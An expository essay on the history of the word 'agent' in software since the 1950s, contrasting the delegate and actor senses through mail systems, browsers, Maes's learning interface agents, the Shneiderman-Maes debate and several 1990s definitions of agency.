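# The word "agent" in software since the 1990s, and why acting for someone is not agency

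## Two meanings of "agent" and how they entered computing

In computing, an agent is a program that carries out a task for a person, an organisation or another program. A mail filter is a simple example. Its user writes a rule, say that every message from a certain shop goes into a folder named "Receipts". The filter then checks the sender of each incoming message and moves the ones that match, whether or not the user is at the machine. It does this sorting on behalf of the user, who once did it by hand, and many programmers consider that enough to make it an agent.

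Philosophers also use "agent" for something that can act, which most of them take to mean doing things intentionally and for reasons. Someone who throws away a letter because she does not want her son to read it is an agent in this sense. It is far from obvious whether the mail filter is one. The user had a reason for writing the rule, but it is hard to find anything in the filter that would count as its own reason for moving a message.

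So the word has two senses. In the delegate sense, an agent is one who acts for another with permission, as an estate agent or a lawyer does. In the actor sense, an agent is one who acts, or can act, whether for somebody else or for nobody in particular. The person or organisation on whose behalf a delegate acts is the principal, and delegation is the handing over of a task together with permission to carry it out. Agency is the capacity to act, the thing an agent in the actor sense must have. (Lawyers also use "agency" for the relation between a principal and a delegate, which does not help.)

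People easily confuse both meanings with a third notion, autonomy of execution, which is a program's ability to carry out its task without a person directing each step. The mail filter has a fair amount of this autonomy, since it can run for years on one rule.

The ambiguity has become more pressing with large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers can run such a model in a loop, where it chooses a software tool, receives the result and chooses again until the task is done, and they call this an agent too. A language-model agent that sorts mail can read the messages, decide which folders to create and explain its choices in writing, in the first person. Like the filter, it is a delegate, but it looks much more like an actor, and people who call it an agent often don't say which of the two they mean.

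### Demons, managers and actors

Reagle (1998), in *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse*, sorted the technical uses of the word into three overlapping periods. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used it from about 1960. During the same period, the designers of the Internet used it for a service that acts on behalf of another. The third period was the 1990s, which he calls the decade of the agents, when there was much hype about intelligent, autonomous programs interacting over networks.

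The earliest AI use that Reagle found, from 1959, fits neither sense well. There "agents", or "demons", were the parts of a larger, self-organising system whose behaviour arose from theirs. One of his two citations is Pandemonium, a design for pattern recognition by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, in which many small demons each detect some feature of the input. A demon of this kind is a component that acts only in the sense that it produces an effect, and it has no principal.

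Reagle also points to case grammar, a linguistic theory that Charles Fillmore set out in 1968. In it, the agent is the one who performs the action a sentence describes, usually the subject of an active sentence. On a loose reading of that definition, "the filter deleted my message" makes the filter an agent, regardless of how the program works. Reagle thinks this general meaning, an initiator of action, led people to write "agent" instead of "program" when they wanted to suggest autonomy and interaction over a network. If he is right, people adopted the word for its connotations, without having to show that the programs had any particular capacity.

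The network designers' usage is easier to trace, because they published their standards and proposals in a numbered series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs), which Reagle went through. In one early RFC, an agent is a program that exchanges messages with others on the network and so needs an identifier. RFC 733, from 1977, uses the word for the sender of an email. The most informative case is RFC 1095, a 1989 standard for managing networks. It puts "managers" on the managing systems and "agents" on the managed ones, and gives the manager the superior role and the agent the subordinate one. It also borrows "proxy" from the law, for a program with the power to act on another's behalf. A proxy acts as an agent to the manager that sends it a request, and as a manager to the device it forwards the request to.

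In the delegate sense, "agent" names a position in a relation, so the same program, with the same code, is an agent from one side and a manager from the other. Agency as philosophers understand it does not depend on such a position. A person can act for reasons whether she is dealing with her employer or her assistant.

Meanwhile, AI researchers were using the vocabulary of acting more loosely. In *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973) proposed to build all programs out of a single kind of object, the actor, which they described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Functions, databases and even numbers are all actors, and everything an actor does consists of sending messages to other actors. In the paper, every actor has an "intention", which is a check that an incoming message satisfies certain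 prerequisites and comes in the right context. An actor that fails to satisfy its intention is a "simple bug". Each actor should either act for itself or delegate the responsibility to another actor that will act.

Acting, intending and delegating are all present, under definitions that even the number 3 can meet. These definitions are unobjectionable as engineering. Hewitt and colleagues explain that they chose the metaphor to stress that control flow and data flow are inseparable, and they defined their terms for that purpose. Confusion arises only when a reader sees the word "intention" in a description of a program and assumes it has its everyday meaning.

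### Who first called a program an agent?

Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, gave a different account of how the idea originated in a 1984 *Scientific American* article on software. He wrote that the idea of an agent came from the AI researcher John McCarthy in the mid-1950s, and that Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when both men were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They envisioned a system that could take a goal from a person, work out the necessary computer operations and ask for advice when it got stuck.

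The part of this account that concerns the idea is fairly well supported. In *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in Teddington, England, in December 1958, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program that people would instruct mainly by telling it facts and what they wanted from it. The program would deduce consequences from these statements, and whenever a consequence was a command, it would carry it out. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include that want, along with the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. From these the program derives a two-step plan and then the command to walk from the desk to the car.

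This is recognisably a system that takes a goal and fills in the steps, but the want is the traveller's, and the program is given it as one more line of logic. McCarthy calls the program the "advice taker" and never uses the word "agent". In 1958 it was a proposal he had not yet begun to program. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. Selfridge, who was in the room, replied to some of the criticisms but added: "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

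The evidence that Selfridge supplied the term is weaker. An obituary, The Tech's *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45* (2008), credits him with coining "intelligent agents" for programs that can observe changes in their environment and respond to them. But it appeared half a century later and may only repeat what had become the standard story. Reagle's citation of Pandemonium is better evidence for the date, but the agents there are components, not helpers that take on a person's goal. Selfridge was linked to the idea of a helper by the late 1960s, when planners of computer networks imagined a program that would handle minor business for its owner and named it OLIVER in his honour. So Kay may well have been right about both men, but neither McCarthy's paper nor Reagle's citations provide a text from the 1950s in which either man calls such a helper an agent.

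Selfridge himself thought that something large was still missing from the programs. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, Husbands recorded him in 2006 saying that AI had done powerful things but had neglected purpose. Parents bring up children by encouraging them, he said, but there is no way to encourage a program because, in his ruder words, it does not care. He granted that a game-playing system with the goal of winning as often as possible does care, "sort of", but said that this is only the beginning. He was talking about the software of 2006, and a remark in an interview is not an argument. Still, Selfridge, who has the best claim to the word "agent", did not think that using it settled whether a program has purposes of its own.

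### How the delegate sense came back

By the early 1990s, AI researchers rarely used "agent" to mean someone who acts on behalf of someone else. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, wrote that this sense had been "all but lost" in AI, and that people used the word in so many ways that it had become meaningless without reference to a particular notion. He knew of one exception, the designers of intelligent interfaces, who spoke of "software agents" carrying out the user's wishes. Economists had also kept this sense in agency theory, the study of principals who must rely on others to act for them.

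What most AI researchers meant instead, according to Shoham, was an entity that functions continuously and autonomously in an environment where other processes take place and other agents exist. This was perhaps the only property they all assumed. Even "autonomously" was vague, and in practice it meant that the thing did not need constant human guidance. That is autonomy of execution and no more. It requires no principal, and it does not require intentions or reasons either. (Shoham's own proposal, to define and program agents in terms of beliefs and commitments, was an attempt at something more exact.)

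Shoham calls the delegate sense of "agent" the original one, but this seems doubtful. The Latin root, *agere*, means to do or to drive. Reagle takes "initiator of action" to be the typical English usage, and the first agents he found in AI were the components of self-organising systems. Most AI researchers may never have used the word in the delegate sense.

Interface designers certainly had the idea of an agent as a helper. Willison (2024), a software developer, describes a concept video that Apple made in 1987, which shows a tablet-like computer called the Knowledge Navigator with an agent named Phil. Such agents would speak to their users, do research for them and manage their calendars. Kay contributed to the concept, so he has some stake in the word's history. His account of the 1950s may project the designers' idea of a helper onto a period when the word was used more loosely.

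The delegate sense then became prominent again. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, which Nwana and Ndumu wrote at British Telecom's laboratories, dates the buzzword to about 1994, although research on agents was by then more than fifteen years old. That year *Communications of the ACM* published a special issue on agents, and a market-research firm published sales estimates that Nwana and Ndumu regard as wild guesses. They consider it no coincidence that the flood of articles arrived with the World Wide Web, which suddenly put a great deal of information online and left people with tedious searches they would have liked to hand to somebody else.

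Nwana and Ndumu give the example of a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. The traveller delegates the arrangements to a program, a personal travel agent, as one would to a secretary. The program negotiates with other programs that represent companies selling travel services, and puts together an itinerary with little or no human help. They describe all these programs as "self-interested", but the interests they describe belong to the companies, which want to make money from what they sell. Each company's program represents it much as a salesman would. The word "self-interested" treats a program that pursues its principal's interest as if it had an interest of its own. This confusion is harmless in a paper about travel bookings, but it would matter more in an argument about what such programs are likely to do unsupervised.

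### "Agentic" as obedience

Psychology has a usage that is the opposite of the current one. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person what most of them believed were painful electric shocks. He attributed their obedience to an "agentic state". Scientific American Mind's *How Communities Shape Our Morals* quotes his definition, in which a person in this state sees himself as "an agent for carrying out another person's wishes". FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* explains that in the opposite state, the autonomous state, people see themselves as responsible for what they do.

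Writing about AI now uses "agentic" and "autonomous" almost as synonyms. A system is called more agentic or more autonomous the more it does without instruction. Milgram's agentic person, by contrast, has stopped directing himself. By that standard the mail filter would be about as agentic as a thing can be, if it had any view of itself. Scientific American Mind uses both senses in one sentence, where Milgram's subjects shift from "moral agents in society" to "obedient agents in a hierarchy".

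Those subjects were people, however, and could still understand an order, hesitate over it or refuse it after taking on another person's purpose. FORRT cites a 2014 meta-analysis that put average obedience across all of Milgram's conditions at about 43 percent, so on average more than half of the participants did not obey to the end. Lawyers and secretaries also have these abilities. They could act before anybody hired them, and their principals rely on that. As long as delegates were human, anyone who knew that someone was an agent in the delegate sense could assume he was also one in the actor sense, and had little reason to keep the two senses apart. The mail filter took up the delegate's role when its user typed in a rule. What can we infer about a program from the fact that it acts for someone?

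## How programs act on someone's behalf

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a public debate over whether people should delegate to software at all. In it, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, described Kasbah, an online marketplace where programs bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. Kasbah shows unusually clearly what a principal hands over when delegating. A user selling a copy of U2's *The Joshua Tree* could tell her program to ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, sell within two months, and keep the price high until near the deadline.

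The user hands over a task, which is to sell the CD, and a permission with a limit, which is to accept any price down to $9. She also hands over some preferences about how to bargain. For many other tasks she would have to add credentials, such as a password, so that other machines treat the program's messages as hers. The program then negotiates with buyers or with their programs, and what she gets back is either a sale or an unsold CD. (Whether the bargain binds her is a question for the law.)

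A program like this can serve its user badly even when it follows her instructions exactly. If somebody offers $11 for her CD in the first week, the program will turn the offer down because she asked it to be tough, and two months later it may sell the CD for $9. A friend selling the CD for her would probably have guessed that she'd take the $11.

### Four agents for one email

Email programs have had "agent" in their official names for decades. The term "user agent" comes from X.400, a set of recommendations on message handling that the international telephone standards body issued in the 1980s. There it means the component through which a single user sends and receives messages, a definition broad enough that it could almost describe a telephone handset. Crocker (2009), in *Internet Mail Architecture*, which describes how Internet mail had come to work by then, presents the program more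 strongly as a delegate. He writes that a message user agent works on behalf of its users and is "their representative within the email service".

When a woman emails her brother, her mail program is her user agent. It creates the message and passes it to a message submission agent, which her mail provider runs and which now usually checks her credentials first. The submission agent adds any missing information, such as the date, and rejects the message if it breaks Internet standards or the provider's policies. It works for her by getting her message ready to go and for the provider by keeping bad messages out. Crocker calls this "dual allegiance", and his diagram splits the submission agent into two halves, one for each side.

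Message transfer agents then relay the message, each moving it one step closer to its destination. A transfer agent uses the envelope, the addressing information that accompanies the message, and does not change what the sender wrote. If the next machine is down, it stores the message and tries again later. Finally, a message delivery agent at the brother's provider puts the message in his mailbox. This program too has two roles, completing the provider's job and carrying out any delivery instructions the brother has left. The mail filter that puts receipts in a folder can run at this stage, as a short script that the recipient's user agent sends to the delivery agent.

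In Crocker's account, responsibility for the message passes from the author's side to the mail service at posting, and from the service to the recipient's side at delivery. Responsibility here has the practical sense of having to deal with a problem, and it ultimately falls on the people and organisations that run the programs.

If a transfer agent cannot pass a message on, it eventually stops trying and sends an error notice to the return address. Crocker says it then "becomes an Author", a role it holds only for that one message. It gives the notice no return address of its own, so that an undeliverable notice does not trigger another. Crocker also points out that one program can fill several roles, such as relaying some messages and delivering others. "Transfer agent" and "delivery agent" are names for jobs in the mail system, which an administrator can assign to a program or take away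 by changing its configuration.

Reports can also go to the wrong person. Suppose the brother has an alias that forwards his mail to two newer addresses, one of which no longer works. The error notice goes to his sister, who does not know about the alias and cannot fix it. The brother could fix it, but he is not notified. Automatic responders cause a different problem. A user who sets one up before a holiday wants her correspondents to know that she is away, but unless the responder follows special rules, it may also write to the members of a mailing list, most of whom have never met her. The responder does what she set it to do, but she did not think of mailing lists when she switched it on.

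### Browsers, spiders and routers

A web browser is also a user agent, but the definition of the term varies between documents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, collects the definitions in a glossary. The one from HTTP/1.1, the 1999 version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, defines a user agent as the client that initiates a request. Its examples include browsers and spiders, the programs that crawl the web. A search company's spider is therefore a user agent while it is making requests, even though no user is sitting in front of it. The 1998 definition for style sheets covers any program that interprets a document and applies its styles.

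A 2002 specification for expressing privacy preferences asks for much more. There a user agent must be "controlled by and act on behalf of only the user". The difference matters because a web server can tell whether something has sent it a request, and so whether it is dealing with a user agent in the HTTP sense. It cannot tell from the request whether the program works only for its user. That depends on what else the program does and on who wrote it. (W3C's 2004 definition of a "web agent" covers both people and software that act on behalf of somebody, so at this level of description it makes no difference which of the two is doing the acting.)

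In network management, the agent on a router is a small program that keeps counts, such as the number of data packets the router has dropped, and sends them on request to a manager program on the operator's computer. It can also change a setting on request, and it can send a report unprompted when a connection fails. Unlike in the email case, the agent already has access, and the manager has to prove that it is authorized to make requests. The agent has hardly any discretion compared with a program that haggles over a CD, and its reports are most of what the operator gets from it.

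### Assistants that learn from their user

In all of these cases somebody writes the instructions in advance. Maes thought this asked too much of ordinary users, who would have to notice that a task could be automated, write rules for it and update the rules as their habits changed. In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok proposed a program that starts with very little knowledge and learns by watching what the user does. They expected this to work only where people repeat the same actions, because otherwise the program has nothing to learn, and where different people act differently, because otherwise a programmer might as well build the knowledge in.

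Their mail assistant stores cases, each of which pairs a description of a message with what the user did with it. The description lists features that the programmers chose, including the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the program computes its distance from each stored message as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. A feature gets more weight if it has coincided with particular actions in the past. For example, if the user's choice of folder has nearly always depended on the sender, the sender gets a large weight.

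The program then takes the closest few cases, five in the experiments, and predicts the action that scores highest among them. It also computes how confident it should be in the prediction:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ / n₁) ÷ (d₂ / n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂) / N

Here N is the number of cases the program looks at, d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases within some maximum distance. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding figures for cases where the user did something else. If the result is negative, the program uses zero. The first factor is high when the cases that support the prediction are close and numerous compared with those against it. The second is low when few of the remembered messages resemble the new one at all.

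The user sets two confidence thresholds. The program suggests an action if its confidence is above the lower "tell-me" threshold, and carries it out without asking if its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold. Suppose a user has set these at 0.5 and 0.9 when her hiking club's newsletter arrives. Of the five closest messages in memory, she saved four in a folder, the nearest at a distance of 2, and deleted one at a distance of 6. All five are within the maximum distance. So d₁ / n₁ is 2/4, or 0.5, and d₂ / n₂ is 6/1, or 6. The first factor is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92, and the second is 5/5, or 1. Their product, about 0.92, is above 0.9, so the program files the newsletter without asking her.

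Then the club's treasurer writes about fees. Of five similar messages, the user saved three, the nearest at a distance of 3, and deleted one at a distance of 5. The fifth is too far away to count. The confidence is (1 − 1/5) × 4/5, or 0.64, so the program only suggests the folder. When a stranger's message mentions hiking, only two similar messages are near enough to count, one she saved at a distance of 4 and one she deleted at a distance of 5. The confidence is (1 − 4/5) × 2/5, or 0.08, so the program leaves the message alone.

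This number measures how consistently the user has treated similar messages, not whether filing the newsletter is a good idea. If she has spent years saving newsletters she never reads, the program will save them too, with high confidence. If the features leave out something important about a message, the program can't take it into account.

Maes and Kozierok gave the user several ways to control and check the program. The user can set a different threshold for each action, such as a higher one for actions that are hard to undo. The program can list what it has done on its own, and the user can mark actions it should not repeat. It can also explain a suggestion by showing the earlier cases it relied on. The explanation is worded in the first person, as what "I" thought the user might want to do, but the reasons it gives are a record of what the user did before. In *Intelligent Software*,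 an article for a general audience, Maes wrote that agent programs differ from ordinary ones mainly in having "a sense of themselves as independent entities". It is hard to find anything in the stored cases, the distances or the two thresholds that fits this description.

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a second assistant, built on the same method, that also had to deal with other people's assistants. To find a time for a meeting, the organiser's program collects from each of the others how well the possible times would suit its user and how important that user considers the other participants. It then multiplies each person's preferences by the importance that the others have assigned to that person, adds up the results for each time and picks the time with the highest total. So a user who delegates her scheduling also lets her assistant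 disclose how she ranks her colleagues. The assistant represents her faithfully, but if her colleagues don't rank her highly, her own preferences will count for little and the meeting may well be set for a time that doesn't suit her.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling assistants on several months' worth of simulated meetings and report that the assistants came to get most of their predictions right. The confidence figure was usually high when a prediction was right and nearly always low when it was wrong. The researchers had invented the meetings and responses from the characteristics they gave to an imaginary professor, her director and her students. They expected the assistants to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

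Maes's better-known 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, described the approach to a wider readership. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture slides on the article, an assistant could now also get advice from other users' assistants. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, from Maes's group, found that this let an assistant make accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as its user switched it on. It had not yet recorded anything its user did, so its confidence was based on other people's habits. Schiaffino (2006) still described the two thresholds as part of the most common approach to deciding when an assistant should act, suggest or do nothing.

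### Should people delegate to programs at all?

Ben Shneiderman, who led the human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, thought much of this was a mistake. He favoured what he called direct manipulation, in which users point at things on a screen, see the result within a tenth of a second and can reverse what they have done. In the 1997 debate he showed a chart of 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department, with some odd yellow lines on it. His team had suspected a bug, but the lines were groups of young people whom the police had arrested for drugs on the same day and the department had then processed together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern, whereas a person looking at the screen spots one at once.

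Shneiderman's deeper worry was that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to treat the computer as the responsible party. He argued that people who can see and predict what a system does will take responsibility for what they do with it, and he wanted it to be clear that programmers or operators cause computer failures. He illustrated the point with his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague took photographs with it during their debate, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it and perhaps the manufacturer, but not the camera itself.

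Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, and did not see why the problem was any different from the one with software in general. She also agreed that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it. But she did not accept that a better display would remove the need to delegate. She argued that the web was too large and changed too quickly for anyone to put it all on a screen, and that people don't want to do some jobs themselves. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't repair it. She would let a mechanic control the details as long as the car came back in reasonable order.

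This seems right about why people delegate, but the mechanic is a convenient example because he is a trained person who can notice that something else is wrong and phone to ask about it. Maes was more careful about programs. She had chosen applications in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, she said that anyone who delegates to a person or a program gives up some accuracy. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt freely below the surface, as a car engine does, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable.

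By the end, the two held fairly similar views, and much of their disagreement was about presentation. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* makes this explicit by separating the agent metaphor from the adaptive functions behind it. A program that has learnt when its user likes to hold meetings could appear as an electronic secretary that negotiates with callers, or as a public calendar that shows them only the times the user would accept. Both versions would use the same learnt rules, but hardly anybody would think the calendar wanted anything.

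In *Agents of Alienation*, the computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He held that an autonomous agent differs from an ordinary editor or filter only in the psychology of the person using it: "You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart." In his account, a user first defers to a program because she has heard that it is smart. She then begins to think of it as a person, and later of herself as something like the program. Without noticing, she limits what she does to the categories the program can handle. A program that builds a model of her makes this worse, because she starts to behave in ways that suit the model. Lanier's example was Apple's Newton, a handheld computer whose owners, as he saw it, contorted themselves over simple notes so that it would seem to understand them.

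Maes conceded that agents make people dumb to some extent, since somebody who never repairs her car never learns how, but said she would rather learn other things. Her answer addresses the loss of a skill, whereas Lanier's complaint was more about people changing their behaviour to suit the agent. Leaving a car with a mechanic doesn't change where its owner drives. But someone who reads whatever a filter selects, and so confirms its picture of her interests, might narrow her reading to fit that picture. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Lanier offers little evidence beyond his own observations of Newton owners.

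Lanier's claim about what makes a program an agent does not depend on those observations. He says that a program is no longer an agent if its user takes responsibility for understanding and editing what it does. Oddly, this means that one of Maes's assistants is not an agent for a user who reads its reports, corrects its mistakes and adjusts its thresholds, but is an agent for her neighbour, who runs the same program and trusts it blindly. Lanier accepts such results, and says that agents exist only in the imagination. He recommended the mail program Eudora as software that encourages people to be smart and autonomous. In August 1995 MIT News described Maxims, an assistant from Maes's group that worked with Eudora and prioritised incoming messages.

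Maes is still optimistic about delegation, but in MIT Media Lab's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, an interview about the newer AI agents, she calls some engineers "extremely naive" for optimising the technology while neglecting how people will use it. She also worries that such agents are still easy to trick.

### What keeps a browser loyal

Shneiderman and Lanier worried mostly about the relation between a user and her program. Another danger is that the program works for somebody else. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on Internet standards, discusses this in his 2026 essay *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*. He asks readers to imagine installing a program from every company and government office they deal with, each with full access to their computer. Browsers make this unnecessary by letting websites use some of the computer's functions while blocking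 access to the rest.

Nottingham attributes the fact that browsers generally act for their users mainly to open standards and competition, rather than to how browsers are programmed. Standards bodies such as W3C decide in public what a website may do, and both sites and users have a say. Because there is more than one browser, a maker that betrayed its users would risk losing them to a competitor. Everybody therefore gets the same terms, which Nottingham compares to collective bargaining. He argues that someone who had to negotiate with each site separately would soon give in from exhaustion, and he takes cookie consent banners as proof.

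On this account a browser is an agent for the sites too, which conflicts with the words "only the user" in the 2002 definition. Nottingham's version is closer to how browsers work, and it makes them look much like the submission agent, which also acts for two parties. However, he may slightly overstate the effect of competition. If standards and rival browsers do have the effects he describes, they have them imperfectly. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, also makes the most widely used browser, and Nottingham himself mentions that it retained data from Chrome's private browsing mode.

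Nobody has settled what an AI agent may and may not do, so a person who uses one built by somebody else has little assurance, beyond contract and product liability law, that it works for her. The operators of the services it contacts cannot tell what it will do with their data. Nottingham thinks confining the agent to a sealed environment won't solve this, because every agent can still request intrusive permissions and people will get tired of refusing. He expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts already govern how the parties behave. Elsewhere he wants standard limits on the tools an agent can call, so that people know what to expect from it.

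One of Nottingham's examples of broken trust is the new version of Outlook. He says Microsoft quietly changed it to send users' passwords for other companies' mail servers to Microsoft's own cloud. The user gave Outlook her password so that it could fetch and send her mail. It still does both, so in Crocker's architecture it is still her message user agent.

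## How researchers tried to tell agents from other programs

A user agent such as Outlook gets its name from its job, but many researchers in the 1990s wanted to use the word "agent" for a kind of program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) recall that when they explained autonomous agents to friends, the friends would say that these sounded just like computer programs and ask how they were different. Franklin and Graesser compared ten published definitions and found no agreement. They suspected that each researcher had started with certain examples and written a definition to fit them, and said that this was certainly true of their own.

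A definition may look sensible when its author applies it, so it is more revealing to try it on other people's examples. Franklin and Graesser discuss four good ones: a payroll program that works out wages when a clerk runs it, a spell checker that goes through a document when the user asks, another that corrects her words while she types, and a thermostat. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings provide a fifth, the transistor, which is an electronic switch that lets a current through or blocks it, depending on a signal.

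### Five definitions

The widest definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), which some 200 colleges and universities used that year. The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program takes in and puts out strings of bits.

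The definition in an IBM white paper, which Franklin and Graesser quote, requires a principal. Under this definition, intelligent agents carry out operations for a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy", and use some knowledge or representation of the user's goals or desires. IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a technical paper from 1996, repeats this almost word for word and adds that agents must run asynchronously, meaning on their own schedule and not in step with the user's commands.

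Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey with the same title as the textbook chapter, set out a "weak notion" of agency with four properties. The first is autonomy, which here means operating without direct intervention and having some control over one's actions and internal state. The second is social ability, or interacting with other agents, and possibly people, in some communication language. Reactivity is responding in good time to changes in the environment, and pro-activeness is taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing "a kind of UNIX-like software process" with these properties. A process in the Unix operating system is just a program that is running, and many of them run in the background for weeks without anybody noticing. (There is also a stronger notion, for systems that researchers describe or build in terms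 of beliefs and intentions.)

Franklin and Graesser themselves required an autonomous agent to belong to an environment that it can both sense and change. It has to keep doing this over a period of time, its actions must serve "its own agenda", and they must make a difference to what it senses later. They wanted to define "agent" in the sense of one who acts. They set aside the sense of one who acts for someone else, reasoning that anyone who does so also acts.

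The most recent of the five comes from Brinnae Bent of Duke University, whose 2025 paper *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* sets three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, adapting the goals to circumstances. It must also keep an updated record of the state of its environment and carry it over from one interaction to the next.

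| | Russell and Norvig | IBM | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Yes | Only if it starts itself | No | No* | No |
| Spell checker run on request | Yes | No | No | No* | No |
| Spell checker that corrects during typing | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably* | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only if it is software | No | Yes* | No |
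| Transistor | Yes | No | No | Not by itself | No |

*An asterisk marks a verdict by the people who wrote the definition. The other verdicts follow from its wording, sometimes with a bit of judgement.*

Russell and Norvig's definition admits all five cases and Bent's admits none, so neither distinguishes between them. The other three definitions each admit only some of the cases, but they differ in which ones.

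### The payroll program

A payroll program meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent because the hours a clerk enters can count as its percepts and the payslips as its actions. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent.

Russell and Norvig apply their definition of an agent even to a clock and to the square-root function on a calculator. They call the clock "a kind of degenerate agent", because it perceives nothing, and add that most clocks always do the right thing. They treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a calculator as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but concedes that this view hardly helps anyone understand calculators.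 I2AI's *Environments & Agents*, a university course page, still includes the question of whether a calculator is an agent. It gives the answer "Technically yes", with the warning that this is no help in designing one.

Under IBM's definition, it matters who starts the program. Franklin and Graesser ask whether "some degree of independence" could cover a payroll program, and what we should say if the program started itself on a certain day of the month. IBM's main example, an agent that helps a user with an Internet newsreader, suggests that such a program would qualify. When a timer signals half past the hour, the agent follows a rule to check for news every half-hour. It finds a new item about Java security and follows another rule, which is to put such items in a special newsgroup for the user. IBM also allows an agent's goals to consist of a simple script, so a payroll program with a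 timer and a script for paying everybody on the 28th has much the same claim to be an agent as the news-checking program.

The weak notion excludes the payroll program because it doesn't monitor anything or take initiative. *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge's chapter for a 1999 textbook on multi-agent systems, mentions payroll as a job for which people are content to have computers as "obedient, literal, unimaginative servants". Bent's criteria exclude the program for a similar reason. It changes its environment by paying wages, but it follows a fixed procedure and makes no plans.

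Franklin and Graesser give two other reasons for not counting a payroll program as an agent. Its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also does not act over time, since it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until the next call. Both reasons depend on details that a programmer could easily change. Many payroll programs store each employee's total pay and tax for the year and read the figures back a month later, so their output does affect their later input. The programmer could also leave the program running all month and have it check the date once a minute. It would then meet the definition about as well as the thermostat does, and would still pay the same people the same amounts.

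### Two spell checkers and a mail filter

A spell checker that runs on request is like the payroll program, and Franklin and Graesser exclude it for the same reasons. They say a spell checker that corrects text as the user types "might well be an agent". It keeps running while the user writes, and each correction changes the text it reads next. They conclude that a program's task does not make it an agent, because both programs check spelling. Both could even use the same dictionary and make the same corrections.

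The second spell checker also fits IBM's definition. It works for the writer without waiting for a command, and its settings, such as a preference for British spelling, represent what she wants. The weak notion is harder to apply. Nobody has to start the program each time, and it reacts promptly, but it responds only to misspellings and interacts with others only by changing the user's words. It fails Bent's test because replacing "teh" with "the" takes no planning.

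Franklin and Graesser list "email filtering agents" as a type of software agent, but whether a filter that moves receipts into a folder meets their definition depends on how it gets its messages. If the mail system hands it each message on arrival, moving one doesn't affect what it receives next, so by their definition it is not an agent. If it scans the inbox every few minutes, moving a message changes what it finds on the next scan, so it probably is an agent. The user would see no difference except a slight delay.

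### The thermostat and the transistor

Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent, though with some unease ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). It senses the temperature, switches on the heating, and later senses the warmer room. It does this continuously, unlike the payroll program. The phrase "its own agenda" is harder to apply, since a thermostat's agenda is whatever temperature somebody has chosen. But Franklin and Graesser allow goals "designed in by some other agent", so "own" requires only that the system pursue some goal while it runs, wherever that goal came from.

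Researchers who shared most of a definition also disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) consider thermostats and xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when its user has new mail. Both take in information from an environment, act on it and need no supervision. Jennings and colleagues say that neither is an agent, because neither is flexible, by which they mean responsive, pro-active and social, the remaining properties of the weak notion. Wooldridge's textbook chapter, published a year later, classes both as agents, though not as *intelligent* agents. The two publications differ because Wooldridge had moved flexibility from the definition of "agent" to the definition of "intelligent agent".

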